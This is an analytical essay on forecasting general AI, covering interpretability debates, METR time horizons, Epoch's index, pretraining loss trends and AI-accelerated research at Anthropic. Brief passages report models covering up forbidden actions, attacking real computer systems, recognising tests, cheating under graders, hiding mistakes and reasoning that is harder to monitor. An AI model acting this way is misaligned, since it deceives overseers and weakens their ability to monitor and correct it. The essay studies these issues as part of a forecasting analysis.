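Amodei's argument is mainly about safety. He wants developers to understand models before they become extremely capable, which assumes that developers can build such systems without understanding them. He compares judging a model's honesty from its behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power, and what weak points let users trick it into ignoring its rules.

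In April 2025, Amodei expected such a scan to work within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing about how such systems work. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He did not propose requiring scans by law, because the methods were too immature for anyone to say what a law should require. By September 2026 he wanted more time for safety work, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he called on companies to slow down.

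A month after the 2025 essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) published a rebuttal in AI Frontiers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that a neural network is a complex system like the weather, and that meteorologists don't make forecasts by tracking every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is closer to a kilobyte, roughly a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, no one would need such a large model. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

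They also think interpretability research has a poor record. In 2023 DeepMind researchers worked for months on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of neurons that seemed responsible for one task. When the researchers changed the format of the task slightly, those neurons accounted for less of the result.

The argument from size is convincing against explaining a model completely, but much weaker against scanning it for particular problems. A doctor can find a tumour without describing every cell in the body. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept something like this. They favour representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons and is the approach Hendrycks's research group uses. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment fits their view fairly well, since it used one broad pattern and didn't trace any circuits.

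The DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion from its own results. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations, but nobody knew how accurate they had to be to be useful. They often did poorly when researchers tried them on practical tasks. The team had expected detectors built from interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model was planning ahead.

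The team has since stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks and works on narrower problems where it can measure success, such as finding a goal other researchers have hidden in a model. It doesn't rule out that the more ambitious approach could work eventually.

### Late 2026

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October, Cammarata argues that researchers have misread the evidence for superposition. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that the two have in common. If most neurons can be explained this way, researchers can study them directly, without first using sparse autoencoders to untangle them.

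He also found that nearly all the neurons in the last layer of an improved InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. The two models were the same size and used the same training data. Engineers had devised the design changes to help deep networks learn, and the changes happened to make the network easier to understand.

An old image model is very different from a modern language model. In November, Goodfire followed up with a study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, according to the study as quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). Researchers might therefore be able to explain most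 of what a model does from the other 8%. But loss is an average over a lot of text, so a small rise could hide the disappearance of a rare ability or a rare kind of misbehaviour. testingthewaters also points out that outsiders can't tell whether the methods would work on the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

Other researchers were less impressed by Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote DeepMind's post, found it interesting but not enough to change the overall picture. Both spoke before the November study, which addresses part of the objection. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

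Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, but has turned over the past year towards research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and what the model was "thinking" at the time often matters.

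Anthropic's 2027 goal was to detect problems, not to explain whole models, so this change doesn't mean the company has abandoned it. The narrower research may even bring the goal closer. But to know whether it can detect "most" problems, Anthropic would have to know how many its tools miss. Researchers can estimate this by planting flaws, but only for the kinds of flaw they think to plant.

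## Do current trends show that general AI is near?

Nobody can yet measure how much of a large model researchers understand, but several groups measure what models can do, and the results have improved very quickly. People who expect general AI within a few years rely mainly on three trends: the length of the tasks models can complete, their scores on indices that combine many tests, and how accurately they predict text. All three measures are narrower than general capability, and in 2026 they didn't move together.

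### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's time horizon is the best-known of these measures. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the calculation. Researchers record how long skilled people take to complete each task, from a few seconds to several hours or more. They then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance equals a chosen level, usually 50%.

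The second step requires a curve, because models fail some short tasks and complete some long ones. METR fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of the human time, according to the tutorial *METR Time Horizons and External Capability Evaluation*. We can write such a curve as

p(T) = 1 ÷ (1 + (T/H)^β)

T is the time a skilled person needs for a task, p(T) is the model's chance of success, H is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 12 hours and β is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task, an 80% chance for a three-hour task and a 20% chance for a 48-hour task. These hours measure how long a skilled person would take, so the model might finish or fail in 20 minutes.

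When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the doubling continues, the horizon after t months will be

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time. To find when the horizon reaches some target H, we turn the formula round:

t = d × log₂(H/H₀)

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 167 times as long, so the horizon has to double 7.4 times to reach it. At seven months per doubling, that takes 52 months, until May 2030. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, puts the doubling time at four months,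 which is closer to the pace of recent models. At that rate, the horizon reaches a working year in July 2028, almost two years sooner.

The starting value is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Working year reached if d is 7 months | Working year reached if d is 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | February 2031 | December 2028 |
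| 12 hours | May 2030 | July 2028 |
| 66 hours | December 2028 | September 2027 |

The dates differ by more than three years, even though they all assume that the trend continues. They are also based on only a 50% chance of success on the kinds of tasks METR uses, which come mainly from software engineering and AI research.

### When the hard tasks run out

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR can find a model's limit only with tasks the model fails. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the collection, which left little to set an upper bound. The newsletter quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the collection has far fewer long tasks than short ones, and that researchers often had to guess how long people would need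 for the long ones.

METR (2026) had enlarged its collection of tasks in January but admitted that few of them would challenge the newest models. The essay *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, so one or two extra successes there would raise a model's horizon significantly. Most of the 14 involved cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, which AI companies train their models to do anyway.

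With so few informative tasks, the choice of statistical method matters more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed less. A starting value 20% lower delays every date in the table by only a third of a doubling time, or about two months at the slower rate. An error in the doubling time shifts the dates far more, because it affects every later doubling.

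Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether multiplying a task's human time by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between two minutes and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Getting from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold rise. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons thus took less improvement in the models than the chart suggests, but the finding doesn't cast doubt on the more recent growth, which took place among the harder tasks.

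Others doubt that the growth was ever exponential. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and finds that the point of fastest growth has already passed. It also proposes a model that separates a system's basic abilities from its reasoning. The first half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so it's impossible to tell which curve the data follow while they are still rising. Later measurements have mostly counted against the S-curve.

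*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, expands an earlier test with more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

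But judgement is also improving. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while the best models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Two ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to stay hard to establish.

### One index from many tests

The research group Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

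Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, when growth in the index sped up by 90%. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Two measures speeding up within months of each other are stronger evidence than one, but they aren't independent if both rely on the kinds of task that companies train for. Three of the four measures Epoch AI examined had sped up, mostly in programming and mathematics. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on work under such tight limits.

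The industry-wide figure also hides differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that each company sped up only once: OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Anthropic's change may just be the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later, though many people attribute it to AI helping with research. Both companies kept their faster pace, but if each speed-up came from one large improvement, that is weaker evidence of ever-faster progress than repeated speed-ups would be.

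A point on the index is also hard to interpret, because the statistical model behind the index sets the scale, much as the designers of an IQ test do. No score on the index means "general", so extending the line predicts future scores but doesn't give a date for AGI. The same AI models follow a straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential on METR's chart, so whether progress counts as exponential depends partly on the units.

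### How well does a model predict text?

Benchmarks get too easy, but a model can nearly always predict text a little better than it does. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers calculate pretraining loss. They give the model a piece of text it hasn't seen and look up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens with probabilities pᵢ,

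loss = −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln pᵢ

In Raschka's example, a model predicts the last word of "I really like chocolate". If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 25%, its loss on that token is 1.39. A better model that gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. For this token alone, it is 4 for the first model and 2 for the second, so the first model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

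Pachocki argued in November 2026 that progress in training such predictors is the key to understanding the course of AI, and he published OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the later rate, the typical probability given to the correct token rises by 17% a year, compared with about 2% at the earlier rate.

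Before 2026 the series was almost flat. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, had very similar losses. OpenAI's products improved enormously between the two, so most of the progress must have come after pretraining. Lorica (2026) gives the clearest example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but he gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Epoch's table puts o3 slightly lower, at 147. Even a 20-point gap equals more than three years of progress at the pace of models without reasoning training, and OpenAI released the two models less than a year apart.

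Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers measure loss on the raw pretrained model, so it doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a forecaster who followed only loss through 2024 and 2025 would have concluded that OpenAI was making little progress.

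### Why did the loss drop in 2026?

AI may have begun to speed up the research that produces better models. If so, we should expect the fast decline to continue or steepen. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation, which METR's report left out. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years before Spud, a model from around March 2026 that Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After Spud, gw suggests, the company had plenty of unused computing power for a few larger runs in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough for such a run, since outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months.

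gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, only that other explanations have to beat it. If it is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either line. At METR's rates, loss fell by between 0.07 and 0.09 from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the following nine months. That averages out at roughly 0.045 a year, twice the earlier rate but less than a third of the recent one.

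The next few models should help to decide between these accounts, because gains from a backlog would eventually run out. OpenAI's figures already include an internal model that METR left out of its fit and that has a lower loss than Astra's. There was therefore still something left to gain, but this doesn't show how long the gains will last. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, gives gw some support. According to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The report adds that the companies used different test data, so their curves can't be compared directly, and that METR now puts OpenAI's speed-up at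 four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

Part of the bend could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this, although Mowshowitz himself doubts it. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for that. If a new tokenizer covers the same code with 10% fewer tokens, the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens, so the loss per token rises by 11% even though the model is no worse. Such a change would have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the earlier line look too flat. It couldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. Raschka mentions that the share of code in the training data could also affect the results. Training on more code would make a model better at predicting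 code, but not necessarily at predicting anything else.

A real break in pretraining should also show up in other measures, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index (MCI) began rising faster in early 2026. Kinniment and two colleagues proposed an explanation in a METR research note on 5 December, according to Techkoll. A model can do better on a benchmark because it predicts each token better, or because it makes better use of a long series of tokens, as reasoning models do. The balance between these two sources of improvement has shifted over time in OpenAI's models, and models can write as much as they need when they are tested for either index. If the gains up to 2025 came mostly from longer reasoning and those of 2026 mostly from pretraining, the indices could have risen steadily.

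METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its reports. The hypothesis fits GPT-4o and o3, which differ in exactly this way. It also means that "seven times faster" is not a measure of capability. The best estimate from the overall indices is that models kept improving at the pace of 2024 and 2025, and the indices don't show a sevenfold speedup over 2025.

### Do the four problems have trends of their own?

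Trends in reasoning more or less show that general AI is near. Epoch's index rose faster once companies trained models to reason, and the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath went from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. However, most of this evidence comes from problems with checkable answers.

Tests of continual learning now exist, such as the June 2026 benchmark by Asawa and colleagues, but they are too new to show a trend. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, and those scores don't show a trend either.

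A trend in alignment would be hard to interpret even if someone collected the data. Gray Swan's cheating tracker began only in December 2026. If cheating rates fall, the models may just have become better at recognising tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The closest thing to a time series comes from four stages of o3's training, over which the grader's influence on the model grew. This suggests that alignment got worse, but it comes from a single training run that didn't include safety training.

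Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure progress in interpretability. They can find more features in a model without understanding any more of what it does.

The lack of a trend matters differently for each problem. If lasting learning is an engineering prerequisite for the kind of AGI someone has in mind, a date based on time horizons leaves out a step whose length nobody knows. That step could take eight months or 15 years, and we couldn't tell which from METR's chart. Alignment and interpretability are mainly safety prerequisites, so the lack of a trend in them doesn't delay general capability. But while we can roughly extrapolate when models might be able to do a year's work, we have no similar way to estimate when anyone could trust them with it.

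### How have extrapolations done so far?

The most detailed forecast to have come due is AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 that describes how AI might become superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events. For each quantity, they calculated the actual pace of change as a percentage of the predicted pace, so a change they expected in 12 months that took 18 would count as 67%. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July they thought 75% was closer.

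Some of their predictions were too high and others too low. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 104% of the pace of a central run of their model, but at only 66% of the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule, including that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but prove unreliable in practice.

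Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and forecasters who do this can be generous, especially when the predictions are descriptive. But they publish the data behind their numerical grades, which show that progress was slower than they predicted. It was still fast, at three-quarters of the very aggressive pace they had forecast. A prediction that progress would stall in 2025 would have been much less accurate.

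The writer Benjamin Todd compared a wider range of forecasters in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Over 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who expects faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and they had reached 94% by September.

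Cotra also came to think her forecast was too low. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Extending the long-run trend from Opus 4.5's five hours gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but she had guessed higher in case the trend was speeding up. By early March, Opus 4.6 had been out for a month, with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, and she called her forecast "much too conservative".

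This record is a good reason to trust short extrapolations over a vague expectation that progress will slow down, but a much weaker one to trust long extrapolations. All these predictions came due within about two years, while task length must double seven more times to go from 12 hours to a year. The predictions also concern things people can look up afterwards, such as benchmark scores and revenue. No result from 2025 could test AI 2027's boldest claim, that AI will automate its own development and then improve itself to superintelligence within a year.

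### What a rising score leaves out

Test designers need tasks they can score, preferably by program and thousands of times, which excludes much of what people do at work. METR says on its methods page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that most jobs don't consist of well-specified tasks with an automatic score, and that its own tasks are "cleaner" than real work. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their success rate fell substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

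Companies train on whatever can be scored, so the tests and the training improve together. Exponential improvement on these tasks is real progress, and a model that can do a month's worth of well-specified programming is valuable whatever its other limits. But these tasks don't represent the full range of human cognitive work, so models could master them much earlier than the rest.

Usefulness also depends on reliability, which a 50% horizon mostly leaves out. Suppose the bakery's monthly accounts take a bookkeeper 12 hours and an AI accountant gets them right half the time. If she checks its work in four hours and redoes the accounts herself when it fails, she spends 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 10 hours on average and saves only two. If checking takes seven hours, she spends 13 hours on average, one more than she would without the system. A firm that wants to skip the checking might need 99% success.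 On the curve used earlier, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of only seven minutes at 99%, though that figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap between scores and real work. He compares data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their employees use AI with a time horizon extrapolated from Epoch's index. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours at 80% success. His central estimates for work inside the companies are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 and 177 times longer. When he compares similar models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between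 June and October than the forecasts implied.

These ratios are too large to take literally. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which was converted from another scale. Some of the employees' requests may also be impossible for any model to fulfil, because a file is missing or the instruction is ambiguous, and this can greatly shorten the 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests fail whatever their length. The model must then succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and the same curve as before, its 80% horizon drops from three hours to 45 minutes, though the model is no less able. Naam himself discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead.

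Still, a factor of four doesn't explain a factor of 33. OpenAI has made a similar admission. Newsroom America reports that the company's models do less well on real tasks set by employees than on the tasks in METR's original collection, which are easier to do and to check. People inside an AI company presumably know how to use its models, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the gap. Part of it may come from missing context and poor memory, which would be another effect of the problem Patel describes.

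Finally, a trend can't show an obstacle that its tests don't measure. METR's tasks begin with all the necessary information and end within one session, so a model with no lasting memory could keep doubling its time horizon for years. Even when an index does measure an obstacle, the total score can obscure it. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 on the scale in *A Definition of AGI*, and GPT-5 scored 57 about 29 months later. At that rate, the score would reach 100 in early 2029. But ten of the points are for long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero, so the total can't pass 90 unless that changes.

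Pessimists can't rely on these charts either, because a chart that can't reveal a barrier also can't show that developers have just got past one. An outsider couldn't have predicted from OpenAI's loss figures for 2024 that reasoning models were about to arrive. The first sign that lasting learning has been solved might be a product that remembers how the bakery's owner records her van.

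## How should a list of unsolved problems change a forecast?

A forecaster with no trend to extend can still guess when researchers will solve a particular problem, but combining several such guesses is harder. Two people can agree on when researchers will solve each problem on a list and still disagree by many years about when AI will become generally capable, because only one of them thinks developers need all the solutions, or because only one expects the solutions to arrive together.

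### The last solution sets the date

If every problem on a list is an engineering prerequisite, general AI can't arrive before researchers solve the last one, however quickly they solve the others. With solutions at times T₁ to T₄, the earliest possible date is

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

Suppose researchers have a 50% chance of solving each problem by the end of 2030. If the problems are independent, like four tosses of a coin, the chance of solving all four by then is

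0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

or about 6%. If they stand or fall together, perhaps because one discovery would solve them all, the chance is 50%.

The median date also moves much later. Suppose that, from the end of 2026, each unsolved problem has the same chance of being solved every month, and a 50% chance of being solved by the end of 2030. If the problems are independent, the chance that all four have been solved doesn't reach 50% until the middle of 2037.

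Most real cases lie somewhere between the extremes, because the problems share some causes. Imagine a 50% chance that AI research speeds up greatly. If it does, researchers have a 90% chance of solving each problem by 2030, and if it doesn't, they have a 10% chance. Each problem still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of solving all four is now

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.33

Every solution is evidence that research has sped up, so it raises the odds for the problems that remain.

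| Problems solved so far | Chance of solving the next one by 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One | 82% |
| Two | 89% |
| Three | 90% |

### Forecasting each problem separately

Bouchard, whose list of six research problems appeared earlier, wants forecasters to break AGI into parts such as continual learning, reasoning and planning, and estimate a date for each. Bouchard guesses most people would then give later dates for AGI than they do when asked about it as a whole. Before estimating, Bouchard wants them to look up how long researchers have been working on each problem. Papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning, which tries to plan at several levels at once, go back to the early 1990s, for example. Much more money is available now, but Bouchard thinks most of it goes into making existing kinds of model bigger and very little into the missing science.

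Listing the unsolved problems shows what someone must believe to make a short forecast. Hassabis's estimate of three to five years implied that researchers would solve several decades-old problems in that time, and Bouchard can't see what would justify such confidence. But a problem's age is a poor predictor of how much longer it will stay unsolved. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years when it was proved, three months after a report that Claude couldn't find a proof.

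### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to 1.6%. Trump got through the first four. Silver's method then gave him a 25% chance of getting through the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this case to explain why he distrusts forecasts that multiply a long list of steps.

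Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people multiply the wrong numbers. They should use the chance of each step assuming that all the earlier ones have succeeded. A candidate who has survived four rounds, for example, is probably stronger than anyone thought. In the example of the four problems, the chance of solving the last one is 90% if the others have been solved, and someone who enters 50% for each problem gets 6% overall instead of 33%. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this rule adjust too little, because it's hard to imagine in advance how much a surprise would change their minds.

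Forecasters also overlook other routes to the same result, so they treat some unnecessary steps as necessary. And people tend to give middling probabilities, which lets a sceptic push any forecast towards zero by adding steps. Even if developers had a 90% chance of meeting each of Bakshi's 23 constraints on general intelligence, multiplying those chances as if they were independent would give only a 9% chance of meeting them all.

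Multiplying is still valid. The chance that several things all happen is the product of their probabilities, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier things have happened. Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Kaufman accepts that people can misuse the method. He had already revised his estimate to drop the steps he thought almost certain to succeed. A commenter on Kaufman's Facebook post recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, broke questions into stages all the time and didn't find it inaccurate.

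When a forecast of general AI multiplies the probabilities of solving each problem, the most important correction is to remove the problems that aren't engineering prerequisites. That excludes interpretability, and also alignment unless misalignment would make a system's unchecked work worthless. Reasoning stays in mainly for work that depends on judgement, and continual learning stays in only under some definitions of AGI.

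Workarounds change the numbers as well. Suppose researchers have a 50% chance of solving lasting learning by 2030, and there is a separate 40% chance that written notes and examples will do the job anyway. The chance that lasting learning doesn't stand in the way is then

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

Four independent problems with the same odds would give 24% instead of 6%.

A forecast can also be too optimistic because its list is incomplete. Hassabis didn't seem sure that he had named everything missing, and Schulman has said that it's hard to know what AI needs. Some obstacles appear only after developers remove others. For example, nobody could study how agents hide mistakes in a 2,000-step job until agents could do such jobs. A forecaster might see a 50% chance that the list omits one necessary problem, and a 40% chance that such a problem would be solved in time. That multiplies the forecast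 by 0.7 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), so the earlier 33% becomes 23%.

An optimist can also misuse the arithmetic by listing alternative routes. Ten independent routes with a 7% chance each add up to a 52% chance that at least one works, even if the forecaster thought none of them promising. A useful check is to estimate the whole outcome separately and compare the two results. If the list gives 6% and the direct estimate gives 40%, the forecaster can look for the step that causes the difference.

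### Could AI research solve the rest?

The strongest reason to expect the solutions to arrive together is that AI may soon do most AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, made this argument in reply to Patel's June 2025 essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast. He wrote that their dates for most things were close. Kokotajlo expected AI to outperform the best human programmers in early 2028, roughly when Patel expected it to manage his taxes. Their only serious disagreement was about learning on the job, which Patel expected in 2032 and Kokotajlo at the end of 2028.

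Kokotajlo's reason was that superhuman programmers would speed up the search for better algorithms, and that full automation of AI research would speed it up further. An advance that intuitively seems to belong in 2032 would then come later in the same year as that automation. He expected progress to come in steps rather than as a single breakthrough. In AI 2027, the company trains its model further every week, then every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. Within months, a more elegant method replaces this clumsy arrangement.

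The argument depends on a large speed-up in research. If lasting learning is four years of ordinary research away in early 2028, researchers would have to work almost five times as fast to finish it in the ten months or so that remain. The argument also assumes that the automated researchers don't themselves need lasting learning. Patel doubted this assumption in 2025 but largely accepts it now.

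### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain about this estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

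Most of the published case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

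METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. So nostalgebraist could be partly right in suggesting that Anthropic was getting, a year late, the gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had in 2024. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

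Outsiders can't check the main conclusion. Anthropic removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because it might help other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment for the work, but one of its staff had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

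METR's conclusion is more credible because it went against what people close to the organisation had expected. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying much the same for months.

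### Why twice as fast may mean ten times the research labour

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. A model's capability depends on how much computing power developers use to train it and how efficiently their methods use that power. If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. If methods previously accounted for half the growth, they must now improve three times as fast.

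Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C, matter equally:

rate of improvement = √(L × C)

If C doesn't grow any faster, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times the labour. Labour then has to keep rising, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. She arrives at roughly ten times today, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

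Cotra compares ten times the labour to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. This differs from hiring ten times as many people, who would have to coordinate and would often duplicate one another's work. She stresses that the figure is very uncertain, and she didn't work on METR's assessment or see the redacted material. Staff reports are weak evidence, since people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them.

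### Forecasts of a superhuman researcher

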